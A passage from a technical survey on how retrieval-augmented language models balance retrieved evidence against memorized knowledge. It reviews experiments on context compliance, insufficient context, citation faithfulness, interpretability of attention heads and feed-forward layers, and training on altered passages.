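Current models defer to text so readily that some researchers now study deference as the fault. In *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?*, Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026) use the term "context compliance" for cases where a retrieved passage overrides the model's own knowledge. They took 2,250 questions and claims, had Gemini 2.5 Flash falsify the accompanying passages by swapping names, shifting dates, adding contradictions or inserting distracting material, and counted how many answers were still true. This measure counts "Germany" as right and "Taiwan" as wrong, the reverse of Longpre and colleagues' scoring.

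In a standard RAG setup, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 63.0% of questions correctly, and three Claude models answered between 76.0% and 79.4%. Claude's lead may be partly an artifact, because Gemini wrote the falsehoods and they may have been more likely to mislead Gemini. Gemini answered only 44.7% correctly without any passages, so the falsified passages must often have contained enough accurate material to help. Its 37% error rate therefore doesn't measure how often the false passages misled it.

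A harsher test inserted common misconceptions, such as the belief that cracking one's knuckles causes arthritis, and accuracy fell to 15.0%. Chen, Qian and colleagues describe this as a worst case, not as typical of search results. It still shows that a model may rarely reject false claims when it hasn't been asked to.

When the prompt instructed Gemini to use the passages but overrule them where they contradicted established facts, its score on the falsified passages rose from 63.0% to 73.5%. The score reached 78.1% with a longer procedure, in which the model wrote out the passage's answer and its own, compared them, identified the false premise and then decided. Most of the additional gain came on passages with swapped names or direct contradictions. But in a pipeline meant to answer only from the supplied documents, the same instruction would allow the model to give the old answer after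 someone corrects a document.

The written comparison does not reliably show which source determined the final answer. Chen, Qian and colleagues put mistakes into the comparison or cut it short, then checked whether the answer changed. Gemini's answer often did, but the changes made little difference to the Claude models' answers, even though the procedure had improved their scores. Something other than the written reasoning must have determined those answers. The model's statement of its own view is also suspect, because it wrote that statement after being given the false passage.

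*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that counting answers in conflict tests shows how often a model follows the text it is given, but not which parts of the text influenced it.

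## How often models fill gaps in the evidence from memory

Conflict tests replace the answer in a text with a different one, so they leave out questions that the text doesn't answer. If a passage about a war doesn't name the enemy and a model answers "Germany", nothing in the passage contradicts it, so a user may not notice that the answer didn't come from the passage.

A model could therefore follow every altered passage and still routinely fill gaps in the evidence from memory. To measure how often this happens, researchers give the model evidence that lacks the answer and check whether it answers anyway.

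### Random documents

The bluntest method is to remove all the relevant text. Krishna, Roy and Iyyer (2021), in *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering*, did this to their own system, which had the best score on a public leaderboard. It answered questions from the Reddit forum Explain Like I'm Five, where people ask things like how jellyfish function without brains and get paragraph-long replies. For each question, the system normally fetched seven Wikipedia paragraphs and wrote an answer. Krishna and colleagues replaced those seven with paragraphs picked at random from Wikipedia.

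The answers were hardly worse when the model received random paragraphs instead of relevant ones. Their score on ROUGE-L, a 100-point measure of overlap with human-written answers, fell from 24.42 to 24.20. People who compared the answers preferred the one written with relevant paragraphs 40% of the time and the one written with random paragraphs 33% of the time. When the model was set to vary its wording more, they slightly preferred the random version, by 37% to 31%.

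Even a check for words shared with the relevant paragraphs would have missed the problem. In the original answers, 34.4% of the nouns and numbers appeared in those paragraphs but not in the question. When the model received random paragraphs instead, the figure was still 31.7%.

Much of the content probably came from the training questions. In a sample of the test questions, 81% had a paraphrase in the training set, so the model could have learned the answers while training on the task. Those memories would be unusually recent, as they were for the T5 models that Longpre and colleagues tested. Krishna and colleagues also suspect that training encouraged the model to ignore the retrieved paragraphs, because the training answers had little in common with them.

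The answers weren't good, either. People preferred human-written ones by 68% to 14%, and one of the system's answers said that many boats have "an airbreathing function" that helps them stay afloat. ROUGE-L is a poor measure of quality, since repeating the question five times scored 20.0, more than an earlier RAG system did. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that the system ignored its documents, but much weaker evidence that the model knew the answers. The system in *Faithful Reasoning*, by contrast, did not ignore its context when Creswell and Shanahan gave it random context.

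### Evidence that is relevant but insufficient

A working search engine rarely returns random pages. More often it returns a page on the right subject that lacks the necessary fact. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, define the difference for a question Q and a retrieved text C:

C is sufficient for Q ⇔ there is some answer A′ that is plausible for Q, given the information in C

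A′ doesn't have to be true, so a system can apply the definition without knowing the correct answer. The passage about declaring war on Taiwan is sufficient because it supports an answer of the right kind. Text that is incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory is insufficient.

The definition allows some background knowledge. The example of Ali and his train comes from this paper. At first, the only information in the text is that he lives in Paris, which is insufficient to tell which country he lives in, since there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding the train to Marseille makes the text sufficient, because nobody can take a train there from Texas. But a text that gives New York as the birthplace of Bob's mother is insufficient to tell where Bob was born.

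Joren and colleagues used Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model, to apply the definition automatically. The model lists the smaller questions that the answer depends on, works through them using the text, and gives a verdict. On 115 cases that people had labeled, it was right 93% of the time, compared with 81% for searching the text for the known correct answer.

They used this rater on three sets of questions. FreshQA's questions are about facts that change over time, while most questions in Musique and HotpotQA require combining facts from several texts. The retrieved text was insufficient for 22.6% of the FreshQA questions and for more than half of the questions in the other two sets. The table shows how often each model was correct when the text was insufficient.

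| Model | FreshQA | Musique | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 44.1% | 61.4% | 59.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 41.2% | 49.5% | 49.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 33.3% | 40.4% | 38.3% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 6.9% | 10.1% | 37.9% |

Joren and colleagues give a range of 35–62% for the best models. The prompt told the models to use only the search results. In Jeripity Venkata's tests, a similar instruction worked almost perfectly when a statement contradicted the model's memory. Such instructions seem to work much less well when the text lacks the answer.

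### Other ways to be right

Not all of these correct answers came from memory. Joren and colleagues read through examples and found eight explanations.

| Explanation | Example |
|---|---|
| The answer is yes or no | Whether the United States has a total eclipse this year |
| The question offers few choices | Which of two bands has more members |
| The model infers a missing link | Who first voiced the character whose series includes *Mickey's Safari in Letterland* |
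| The model recalls a missing fact | Which sitcom role the star of *Claudine's Return* played |
| The model cross-references long lists | How many cyclists have won all three women's Grand Tours in one year |
| The model guesses what an ambiguous question means | Who is married to a cast member of *King of the Mountain* |
| The rater or the grader made a mistake | |
| The model can answer without any text | |

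The researchers believe the last explanation accounts for most of the 35–62%. But models still gave many correct answers after the researchers removed the questions that models could answer without text. The *Claudine's Return* example helps explain why.

The full question asks which role the film's star played on *Married... with Children*. The retrieved text lists the film's actresses but not their sitcom roles. The star is Christina Applegate, who played Kelly Bundy, so a model can take her name from the text and recall the role. Without the text, it might fail because it may not remember who starred in an obscure film. A researcher who discounted only the answers the model could give without the text would then credit "Kelly Bundy" to the evidence, although the model recalled the role from memory.

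Altering the passage wouldn't expose this either. If someone replaced Applegate's name in the cast list with that of Katey Sagal, another star of the sitcom, the model would presumably answer "Peggy Bundy". It would seem to be following the text, even though the text still wouldn't mention any sitcom role.

The rater's mistakes probably explain only a small part of the results. Its published error rates imply that four of the 53 texts it labeled insufficient were actually sufficient. At that rate, such mistakes could account for at most about 8 of the 35 to 62 percentage points, though the rater may do worse on longer texts.

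Lucky guesses are harder to estimate. *DyadMem* (2026), which tests how well AI agents remember the people they work with, offers a clue. Its answers depend on stored notes about a user, which a model is unlikely to have seen in training. The retrieved notes didn't support 7.94% of Kimi K3's answers that received credit. Based on Joren and colleagues' figures, the same share for GPT-4o on Musique is about 48%. The tasks differ too much for a precise comparison, but guessing and loose grading alone seem unlikely to produce a share that large.

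The rate also depends on which facts are missing. Joren and colleagues chose 115 test cases to be hard, and people labeled the evidence in 52 of them as insufficient. On those 52, five models answered correctly only 8% to 23% of the time and declined to answer 50% to 73% of the time. A company's internal documents may resemble this set more than HotpotQA, since few of the facts in them would have appeared in a model's training data.

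### Whether retrieved text makes models less willing to decline

Joren and colleagues also found that models declined fewer questions when given retrieved text. The share they declined fell from 84.1% to 52% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 34.4% to 31.2% for GPT-4o, and from 100% to 18.6% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Joren and colleagues suggest that having any text at all may make a model more confident.

Gemini's drop from 100% on FreshQA is less alarming than it looks, because the text was sufficient for 77.4% of the questions. A system that declined exactly when the text was insufficient would have declined 22.6% of them, close to Gemini's 18.6%. We can't tell from the total whether Gemini declined the right questions.

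In *DeclineCraft*, Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026) counted only questions that a model should decline, and found the opposite effect. They tested 27 models, most of them newer, on questions about the video game Minecraft. The models could search the game's wiki only as it stood on March 31, 2025, and 300 of the 1,000 questions concerned features from pages created after that date. One of those was how many armor points copper horse armor provides. The answer is four, but the search finds only leather, iron, gold and diamond armor.

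Gemma 4 31B replied that the text didn't contain the answer. Qwen3 32B answered that copper horse armor wasn't a recognized item and so would provide 0 points. Llama 3.3 70B, answering without any retrieved text, made up a figure of 8. Thakur and colleagues count only the first response as correct, because the Qwen model had no evidence that the item didn't exist.

On average, models correctly declined 17.1% of these questions without retrieved text and 56.4% with five retrieved passages. Perhaps a list of the other kinds of armor makes it easier to detect that copper is missing. But when models could request up to two more searches, the rate fell to 46.4%, and accuracy on the answerable questions rose only slightly, from 68.5% to 69.3%. For example, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B correctly declined a question about a new creature, the Sulfur Cube, but after searching further, it answered using a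 passage about Magma Cubes.

Larger models answered more of the answerable questions correctly, but neither larger nor newer models were reliably better at declining to answer the unanswerable ones. So Joren and colleagues' finding that models often answer without enough evidence isn't limited to models from 2024.

Thakur and colleagues chose these questions so that the models wouldn't have the answers in memory either, which means the results don't measure how often a model fills a gap with a *true* remembered fact. Their prompt didn't forbid the use of memory. A model would presumably decline even less often on a better-known subject, where it has a plausible answer stored.

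### Allowing and forbidding memory

Another way to detect remembered facts is to ask the same question under different rules. Elchafei, Swain and colleagues (2026), in *Facet-Level Tracing of Evidence Uncertainty and Hallucination in RAG*, split 1,500 medical questions and 3,000 HotpotQA questions into about 35,000 smaller ones, which they call facets. Three fairly small models answered each facet in three modes. In strict mode, the model had to answer from the retrieved passages alone or return "NO_ANSWER". In soft mode, it could also use general knowledge. In the third mode, it had no passages.

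Elchafei and colleagues labeled evidence "overridden" when the search had found relevant passages but the model succeeded only in a mode that allowed it to use memory. This applied to 28.4% of the medical facets and 42.3% of the HotpotQA facets. The search had found nothing relevant for only 7.0% and 5.8%. They conclude that models ignore good evidence much more often than the search fails to find it.

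Their own example suggests a different reading. The question is which Oklahoma player in the 1951 Sugar Bowl, a college football game, later won the Heisman Trophy. GPT-4o mini or its counterparts returned no answer in strict mode but gave the correct one, Billy Vessels, in the other two modes.

Software rated the best passage as very similar to the first facet, at 0.82, but found no support for the soft-mode answer in any passage. A passage can be about the right game without naming the player. If that happened here, the model filled a gap in the evidence rather than overriding it, and it was right to decline in strict mode.

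The labels therefore don't distinguish overriding from supplementing, so the 28.4% and 42.3% include both. Another flaw in the example is that its second facet, "Did Billy Vessels win the Heisman Trophy?", gives away the answer to the first.

The scores for whole questions are easier to interpret. They measure overlap with the correct answer, from 0 to 1.

| Questions | Model | Strict | Soft | No passages |
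|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, hard | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.473 | 0.579 | 0.515 |
| HotpotQA, hard | GPT-4o mini | 0.411 | 0.609 | 0.427 |
| HotpotQA, hard | Llama 3 8B | 0.149 | 0.296 | 0.195 |
| Medical, complex | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.176 | 0.357 | 0.340 |
| Medical, complex | GPT-4o mini | 0.089 | 0.161 | 0.127 |
| Medical, complex | Llama 3 8B | 0.226 | 0.306 | 0.306 |

Soft mode scored highest or tied for highest in every row, and strict mode scored lowest. On complex medical questions, allowing Gemini to use memory doubled its score, while giving it passages as well raised the score by only 0.017 over memory alone. A developer who tests only soft mode could easily credit the passages with accuracy that came mostly from the weights. The scoring puts strict mode at a disadvantage, though, because a model gets no credit for declining to answer, even when the passages don't contain the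 answer. Soft mode also made the answers worse for about 30% of the questions.

A developer could use the same comparison to find likely cases of supplementing, by looking for answers that appear only when the prompt allows the model to use its memory. This would miss some cases, because a model may use its memory even in strict mode, as the models in *Sufficient Context* apparently did.

### Remembered facts in longer answers

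A longer answer can mix facts from the evidence and from memory in one paragraph. Tao, Hiatt and colleagues (2024) measured this mixture in *When Context Leads but Parametric Memory Follows in Large Language Models*. They broke 200 Wikipedia articles into sentences of one fact each and gave nine models between 2 and 50 of these sentences, followed by a request such as "With this information, tell me about Boeing 717." They then split each answer into single facts and used software to check whether the supplied sentences supported each one.

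In the Boeing example, GPT-4o received four facts about the plane's type, engines and seating. It repeated them and added that the plane can carry up to 117 passengers, with nothing to indicate that the last figure came from elsewhere.

With 30 or more supplied sentences, about one third of the facts in an average answer did not come from the supplied text. Adding more evidence didn't always reduce the unsupported share. For GPT-4o, it was 31% with 10 sentences and 33% with 50, because the answers grew longer as the evidence did. For Claude 3 Opus, it fell from 52% to 28%.

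Tao and colleagues classify everything the text doesn't support as parametric knowledge, so their one-third figure includes invented facts and misreadings as well as true memories. The models were also free to add material, since the request didn't tell them to leave anything out. When the researchers asked for an answer "using the provided context only" on a sample of 20 topics, the answers contained very little remembered content.

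That seems to conflict with the many correct answers that Joren and colleagues got under a similar instruction. The results may differ because a model writing about the Boeing 717 can leave out the passenger capacity and still give a useful answer, while a model asked for exactly the missing fact can comply only by refusing to answer.

### Citations for remembered answers

A model may attach a citation to a remembered fact, which makes it harder for readers to spot that the fact came from memory. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) calls this "a misleading facade of credibility". The test in which Wallat and colleagues pasted cited phrases onto other documents measures this imperfectly. Their percentages cover only the 63% to 70% of answers that repeated the pasted phrase, and they didn't measure how often the model would have cited the same documents without the phrase.

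In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) added that comparison and repeated the test on the much smaller Qwen2.5 7B. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. The researchers then added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman television episode. The model gave the same answer but cited that summary instead, although the article about Ledger was still in its input.

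Adding the words to a retrieved passage that the model hadn't cited moved the citation to that passage for 9.1% to 14.8% of the cited sentences on three sets of questions with Wikipedia passages. With web pages, the citation moved for only 2.9%. It never moved without the added words, so they must have caused the change.

The comparison mattered more for passages that the model had already cited for another sentence. The model had cited all of these before the edit, and it still cited them somewhere in its answer 79% to 90% of the time afterward. Because the edit hadn't increased citations, this high rate isn't evidence of false citation. Counting only citations attached to the relevant sentence gave 10.6% to 19.7%. Wallat and colleagues' 55% for the same kind of document may therefore be too high.

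Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same Qwen model by rewarding correct answers. None cited more faithfully than the original, and one was slightly worse. The rewards didn't depend on which passage the agents cited, so the training didn't reinforce faithful citation.

Like the original test, this one doesn't show that the answers came from memory, since the article about Ledger was still in the input. Khan and Bhuyan also point out that the added words were in the passage, so citing it could count as following the instruction to answer from the passages. But if a few matching words are enough for a model to cite a passage, it can also attach a citation to a fact it remembered. A model that recalls "Kelly Bundy" might cite a page that mentions the character without naming the actress, and a reader would notice only by checking whether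 the page connects the two.

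## What happens inside the model when memory and evidence compete

If neither the answer nor its citations show where a fact came from, a developer might look inside the model. When a model's weights are public, researchers can record and change the numbers it computes as it answers. If separate parts of the model handled remembered and supplied facts, a developer could monitor the memory parts or switch them off. Researchers have found parts that favor one source in a particular kind of conflict, but many of those parts also have other functions, and some have the opposite effect when the passage changes.

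### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text in a stack of layers. For each token, the model keeps a running vector called the residual stream, and every layer adds to it:

x_ℓ = x_(ℓ−1) + a_ℓ + m_ℓ

Here x_ℓ is the vector after layer ℓ, a_ℓ is what the layer's attention heads add, and m_ℓ is what its feed-forward layer adds. Attention heads bring in information from other tokens, such as a city's name earlier in the prompt. Feed-forward layers work on each token's vector separately and seem to store much of what a model has memorized. After the final layer, the model turns the last token's vector into a probability for every possible next token.

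Each part of the model adds its own contribution, so researchers can estimate how much that part shifted the model toward one answer over another. They can also set a part's contribution to zero and see whether the answer changes.

### Heads that favor one source

Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, looked for individual attention heads that determine which of the two sources the model uses. They used the false-capital prompts that Fouilhé and colleagues later adopted. When a prompt gave London as Poland's capital, for instance, they calculated how strongly the output of each of the 384 heads in Pythia 1.4B favored "Warsaw" over "London". They did this for 100 prompts that the model had answered with the remembered capital and 100 that it had answered with the false one. A few heads consistently favored either the remembered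 capital or the false one.

They then multiplied the output of one memory-favoring head by −0.7 and ran nearly 63,000 prompts. The share of answers that followed the text rose from 26% to 86.2%, and the share that followed memory fell from 43% to 4%. But a negative multiplier does more than remove the head's contribution, because it turns a push toward "Warsaw" into a push away from it. The result therefore doesn't show that "Warsaw" normally reached the answer through this head alone. Amplifying the same head had less effect, raising the share of remembered answers only to 50%.

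The head also seems to deal with geography rather than memory in general. The words it promotes most strongly are largely geographical. When Yu and colleagues applied the same adjustment to other kinds of facts, such as which company developed a computer chip, the model gave fewer remembered answers, fewer answers from the text, and more answers that matched neither.

Some attention heads help the model both recall facts from memory and use information in the prompt. *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) describes one head that can turn a country's name into its capital using only its own weights, and another that passes the country's name to the position where the model forms its answer. The second head is also active in tasks that depend entirely on the prompt, so removing it would probably impair the model's use of the prompt as well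 as its recall.

Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, found groups of heads with broader effects. They tested GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model with 1,200 heads, on capitals it knew. They stopped the last token of the prompt from attending to particular words and measured the effect on the remembered answer. Blocking the false capital made the remembered answer more likely, but blocking the country's name in the false statement made it less likely. So the model recalled the true capital partly from the country's name in that statement.

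This matters for pipelines that withhold the question from the answerer. A selected sentence stating that the capital of France is Rome can still prompt a model to recall "Paris". But the prompts in this experiment always included the question, so the experiment doesn't show how strong that cue would be alone.

To find the heads responsible, Jin and colleagues ran each prompt normally and again with a placeholder instead of the false capital. They then inserted one head's output from the second run into the first and measured how the probabilities of the two answers changed. Their method, PH3, removes the heads that most hinder the desired source by setting them to zero. Across eight models, removing one set of heads raised the average share of remembered answers from 49.7% to 93.7%, and removing another raised the share of text-based answers from 50.3% to 88.8%.

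The heads that Jin and colleagues identified using questions about capitals also helped with other questions, but unevenly. In GPT-2 XL, the share of remembered answers rose from 59.2% to 97.9% on capitals, but only from 41.5% to 53.1% on continents. The models were small and old by current standards, with at most 13 billion parameters, and the researchers didn't test how removing the heads affects a model's other abilities.

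### Heads that change roles

If a head always favored memory, its effect shouldn't depend on how the false passage is written. Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, tested this with Google's Gemma 2B. They used two versions of each prompt, one that stated the false capital in a single sentence and one that supported it with a coherent, persuasive paragraph. The table shows four heads whose removal made the model more likely to follow the single sentence, along with the effect of removing the same heads when the prompt used the paragraph. The numbers are changes in the probability of the text's answer, on a scale from 0 to 1.

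| Head removed | Single false sentence | Coherent false paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 8, head 0 | +0.18 | +0.04 |
| Layer 15, head 6 | +0.16 | +0.08 |
| Layer 9, head 3 | +0.13 | −0.17 |
| Layer 13, head 5 | +0.11 | −0.13 |

The last two heads made the model rely less on the text when it was a single sentence, but more when it was a paragraph. A developer who identified these heads using short altered sentences, then removed them from a system that processes ordinary documents, would make the model rely more on memory.

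Whole layers behaved similarly. Removing almost any attention or feed-forward block made the remembered answer less likely when the prompt contained no false statement, but more likely when it contained the coherent paragraph. The same blocks evidently help the model recall a capital in one prompt and copy a false one in another.

Removing more heads can also work less well than removing fewer. With the coherent paragraph, the average probability of the remembered answer was 0.03. Removing the most effective head raised it to 0.12, and removing the top three raised it to 0.24, but removing ten raised it only to 0.14. Li and colleagues suggest that changing an early head alters the input to later ones, which then behave differently.

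Their method, JuICE, addresses this by choosing about five heads that help in every type of conflict tested. It runs the model once to record those heads' outputs, then runs it again and adds scaled copies of them. This could almost completely reverse a model's tendency to follow even the coherent paragraphs. So developers can steer a model toward one source without finding parts that handle only that source. This is less helpful to a developer who wants to know which source produced an answer, since the steered parts may carry information from both.

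### Feed-forward layers that add stored facts

Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024), in *ReDeEP*, moved from capitals to realistic RAG answers, in which people had marked claims that the retrieved text contradicted or didn't support. They computed two scores as Llama 2 7B wrote each token. The first takes the parts of the retrieved text that a head attends to most and measures how similar they are in meaning to the token being written. The second concerns what a feed-forward layer adds:

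parametric knowledge score = JSD(q_before ‖ q_after)

Here q_before and q_after are the next-token probabilities the model would produce if it stopped just before and just after the layer. JSD is a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. A high score means the layer changed the prediction a lot.

Of the model's 1,024 heads, 1,006 had a higher average context score on accurate answers than on flawed ones. The heads whose scores tracked accuracy best tended to be copying heads, which copy words from one part of the text to another, though the correlations were moderate, at 0.41 and 0.46. In the later feed-forward layers, the parametric score was higher for flawed answers. The heads usually attended to the right passage. The more common failure was that the model lost the information from that passage before it finished the answer.

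To test for cause and effect, Sun and colleagues added noise to the copying heads' attention and amplified the later feed-forward layers. Both changes reduced the probability of accurate answers more than the same changes to other heads and layers did. This is good evidence that these parts matter to accurate RAG answers, but weaker evidence that the second score measures memory. A feed-forward layer can also change a prediction by fixing the grammar or drawing an inference from the passage, and the score would count those changes too. They describe the scores as proxies that may not be exact.

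The human labels also limit the method because they record only whether the retrieved text supports an answer. If the model answers "Germany" from memory and the passage happens to agree, the answer is labeled accurate, so a detector fitted to these labels learns to treat it as a success.

### Detecting a conflict before the answer

A simpler approach is to train a small classifier, called a probe, on the residual stream. In *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts*, Zhao, Du and colleagues (2024) gave Llama 3 8B a set of questions, each with a passage that either supported or contradicted its memory. They recorded the vector at the last token of the prompt, before the model wrote anything, and trained the probe to tell the two cases apart.

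In the first few layers, the probe did no better than chance. Its accuracy began to rise around layer 8 and peaked at about 90% at layer 14. A second probe, which predicted whether the model would answer from memory or from the passage, improved until layer 16. Zhao and colleagues infer that the model detects the conflict first and selects a source slightly later. But finding information at a layer with a probe doesn't show that the model uses it there.

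The main results also come from Longpre and colleagues' altered passages. Swapping names leaves clues in the surrounding text, so the probe may have partly learned to recognize edited text. Running it on passages that were edited the same way but concern facts the model has not learned would help test this, because those edits have no memory to contradict.

Even so, the probe is probably the most practical use of a model's internals so far. It takes almost no compute to run, and it could warn a user that the text conflicts with the model's memory before any answer appears. GPT-3.5 did poorly when Wang and colleagues prompted it directly to report such conflicts.

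### Why photographs make the difference visible

Evidence about timing comes from models that read both text and images. In *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress*, Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick (2026) gave these models a false written statement about a celebrity, a building or an artwork. They then asked a question about that subject, naming it in one version and showing a picture of it in the other. They used only cases where the model could recognize the subject and answer correctly without the false statement. The table shows how often three of the models gave the remembered answer despite the false statement.

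| Model | Building's country: name | Building's country: picture | Artist: name | Artist: picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 2.2% | 83.0% | 5.6% | 37.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 21.8% | 34.8% | 4.0% | 52.2% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 88.8% | 98.9% | 25.9% | 74.5% |

The larger Gemma 3 27B showed little difference, as did most models on some other questions, such as when a celebrity was born. But the gaps that did appear were often very large, even though the false statement appeared in the text both times.

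In ordinary recall, the feed-forward layers at the tokens that name or show the subject add facts about it to its vector, and later attention heads pick out the one that the question asks for. Paraselli and colleagues stopped the subject's tokens from attending to the false statement. When the subject was a name, the model shifted strongly toward memory, and most of that shift disappeared when they also held the feed-forward layers' contributions at their normal values. Blocking attention made little difference when the subject was a picture. So when the subject is named, the false statement seems to work early, by reducing how much the feed-forward layers recall. A picture takes longer to identify, and by then the false statement no longer suppresses the recall.

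This fits Fouilhé and colleagues' finding that the remembered answer and the text's answer become clearly distinguishable only in the second half of the network. The passage can weaken recall in the earlier layers, and the effect can show up in the prediction later. So a monitor placed on the late layers could miss the point at which the model recalled the fact or failed to.

Tests with written names may badly underestimate how often a pipeline that answers questions about photographs will rely on memory instead of the evidence. Asking the model to reason step by step did little to close the gap, but giving it more visual information in the context helped.

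### ParamMute and its eight layers

The most developed attempt to switch memory off is ParamMute, which Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ParamMute*, built mainly on Llama 3 8B. Each feed-forward layer consists of thousands of units called neurons. The researchers measured the share of neurons with positive activation in each layer, averaged it over the tokens of an answer, and compared two groups of answers:

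ΔR_ℓ = average share in unfaithful answers − average share in faithful answers

Most layers showed little difference, but a band of middle-to-deep layers was more active for unfaithful answers. ParamMute takes the eight layers with the largest gaps and scales down their activations:

FFN(x) = (λ · σ(Kx))ᵀ V

K and V are the layer's weights. K determines which neurons respond to the input x, the function σ sets how strongly they respond, and V contains what each neuron adds to the residual stream. With λ = 1 the layer works normally. ParamMute sets λ to 0, so the layer adds nothing.

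To get the two groups of answers, Huang and colleagues built a benchmark called CoFaithfulQA from six existing question sets. They asked the model each question five times without any text and kept the question if the same answer came up at least three times. Two other models, GPT-4o and GLM-4-plus, judged whether that answer contradicted a passage containing the correct answer. Human annotators agreed with those judgments 90.4% of the time on average. The passages are real and accurate, as in Kortukov and colleagues' tests, so the benchmark avoids the oddities that come from swapping names in a text.

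But both the "faithful" and the "unfaithful" answers came from memory. They are closed-book answers, labeled by whether they agree with the passage or contradict it. The comparison used to pick out the eight layers therefore separates right memories from wrong ones, and doesn't directly separate remembering from reading.

After suppressing the layers, ParamMute trains the model further, in a step called adaptation. One part of the training rewards the correct answer when the passage is present. The other applies this penalty:

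L = max(0, γ − log P(y | q, c) + log P(y | q))

Here y is the correct answer, q is the question and c is the passage. The penalty disappears once adding the passage to the question makes the answer sufficiently more probable. The required margin γ rises from 1 to 5 during training, and at 5 the answer must be about 150 times more probable with the passage than without it.

The results below are averages over the six sets and include only questions where the model's memory contradicts the passage. Context recall measures how well the model's answers match the passage's answer, and memory recall measures how well they match the remembered answer.

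| Version of Llama 3 8B | Context recall | Memory recall |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 63.4% | 10.9% |
| Ordinary training on questions with passages | 67.8% | 6.8% |
| Training that includes altered passages | 69.2% | 6.9% |
| Suppression without adaptation | 68.6% | 6.3% |
| Adaptation without suppression | 69.5% | 7.0% |
| ParamMute, both steps | 69.5% | 6.2% |

ParamMute has the best figures, but by small margins. Ordinary training alone removed most of the excess memory recall, and suppression then lowered it by less than a percentage point. On ConFiQA, a separate benchmark of altered passages, ParamMute raised context recall on the simplest questions from 26.2% to 81.2%, but ordinary training alone reached 78.0%.

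The choice of layers mattered less than one might expect if a few layers controlled memory recall. Suppressing eight random layers instead gave 67.7% context recall and 7.2% memory recall. Suppressing the attention heads in the chosen layers gave 68.4% and 6.8%. The eight feed-forward layers seem to be the best target, but these results are not evidence that memory is confined to them.

Suppression greatly lowered the score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 64.1% for the ordinarily trained model to 9.9% for ParamMute. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions with four options each, the score fell only from 29.2% to 27.9%, but both scores are close to the 25% expected from guessing. Huang and colleagues interpret the overall drop as a sign that the method suppresses parametric knowledge, but school word problems require few stored facts. The suppressed layers must therefore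 contribute a great deal to reasoning, or at least to the way the model carries it out.

An operator can turn the layers back on for other work by setting λ = 1, which returned the mathematics score to 63.7%. That helps less when a question requires both evidence and calculation, such as working out a notice period from several clauses of a contract. The mathematics test didn't supply any passages, so it can't show how much less accurate such answers would be. The paper's appendix also gives conflicting accounts of how suppression affects answers that already agree with the passage. In one, those answers become slightly more probable, and in the other slightly less.

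ParamMute did not eliminate answers from memory either. Huang and colleagues examined 50 of its errors and attributed 11 to remembered facts, typically dates, counts and names. When they asked those 11 questions five times each, the model gave the same wrong answer every time for eight of them, which suggests that the memories still overriding the evidence were mostly firmly held ones.

### What conflicts can't reveal about agreement

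Zhao and colleagues could train their second probe, which predicts the source of an answer, only on questions where memory and the passage conflict, because the answer shows which source the model used only when the two disagree. If both give "Germany", the probe will still return a prediction, but nobody has correct labels for such cases to train the probe on or to check it against.

Removing the memory-favoring heads also doesn't establish whether the model recalled "Germany" or read it. As with erasing a fact from the weights, the model may still answer "Germany" even if the intact model had recalled it. If the answer disappears, the developer may have removed something the model needs for reading.

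Developers would also need to test any such tool again for each model and prompt. Replacing one false sentence with a paragraph reversed the effect of two of the heads in Gemma, and the wording of the question can change which source a model follows. Developers who use a commercial model through its maker's interface usually can't inspect its activations.

Jin and colleagues came closest to testing what happens when memory and evidence agree. They gave GPT-2 XL two statements, the first naming a country's true capital and the second a false one. The model gave the capital it remembered 97.6% of the time. It copied the name from the first statement, whereas it had drawn the true capital from its stored knowledge of the country when it was given only the false statement. The order of the statements may account for some of the preference for the remembered capital, but Xie and colleagues found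 a similar preference for remembered answers in much larger models. If a search returns an outdated page along with its correction, a monitor that detects copying could correctly report that the answer came from the documents, even though the model's memory determined which document it copied.

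## Training on altered passages and its first results

Developers who can't isolate the parts of a model that recall facts can still train the whole model to favor the passage over its memory. The best-known method trains the model on altered passages, which researchers first used as tests. Software edits a passage so that the remembered answer is wrong, and developers then train the model to give the answer that the edited passage supports.

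Ordinary training on questions with passages doesn't reliably teach a model to prefer the passage over its memory, because the passages agree with what the model may already know. A model that reads "Germany" in the passage gets the same credit as one that recalls it. In *Faithfulness-QA*, Ju, Wang and Zhang (2026) argue that only a passage that contradicts the model's memory can distinguish reading from recall, so they built 99,094 altered passages for training.

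An ordinary training example consists of a question q, a passage c and an answer a. Training lowers this loss:

loss = −log P(a | q, c)

P is the probability that the model gives to the answer. A model with the answer in its weights can bring this loss close to zero without using the passage at all. The altered example keeps the question but has a different answer, a′, throughout the passage:

loss = −log P(a′ | q, c′)

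A model that recalls the old answer now does badly. The question gives no clue to a′, so the model has to get it from the passage, unless it is trained on the example so often that it memorizes the false answer too.

### One question with four passages

Neeman, Aharoni and colleagues built DisentQA's training set by turning each question into up to four examples. Here the question is which country borders both Belarus and Romania.

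| Type | Passage | Answer from the passage | Answer from memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | Ukraine borders seven countries, including Romania and Belarus | Ukraine | Ukraine |
| Altered | Brazil borders seven countries, including Romania and Belarus | Brazil | Ukraine |
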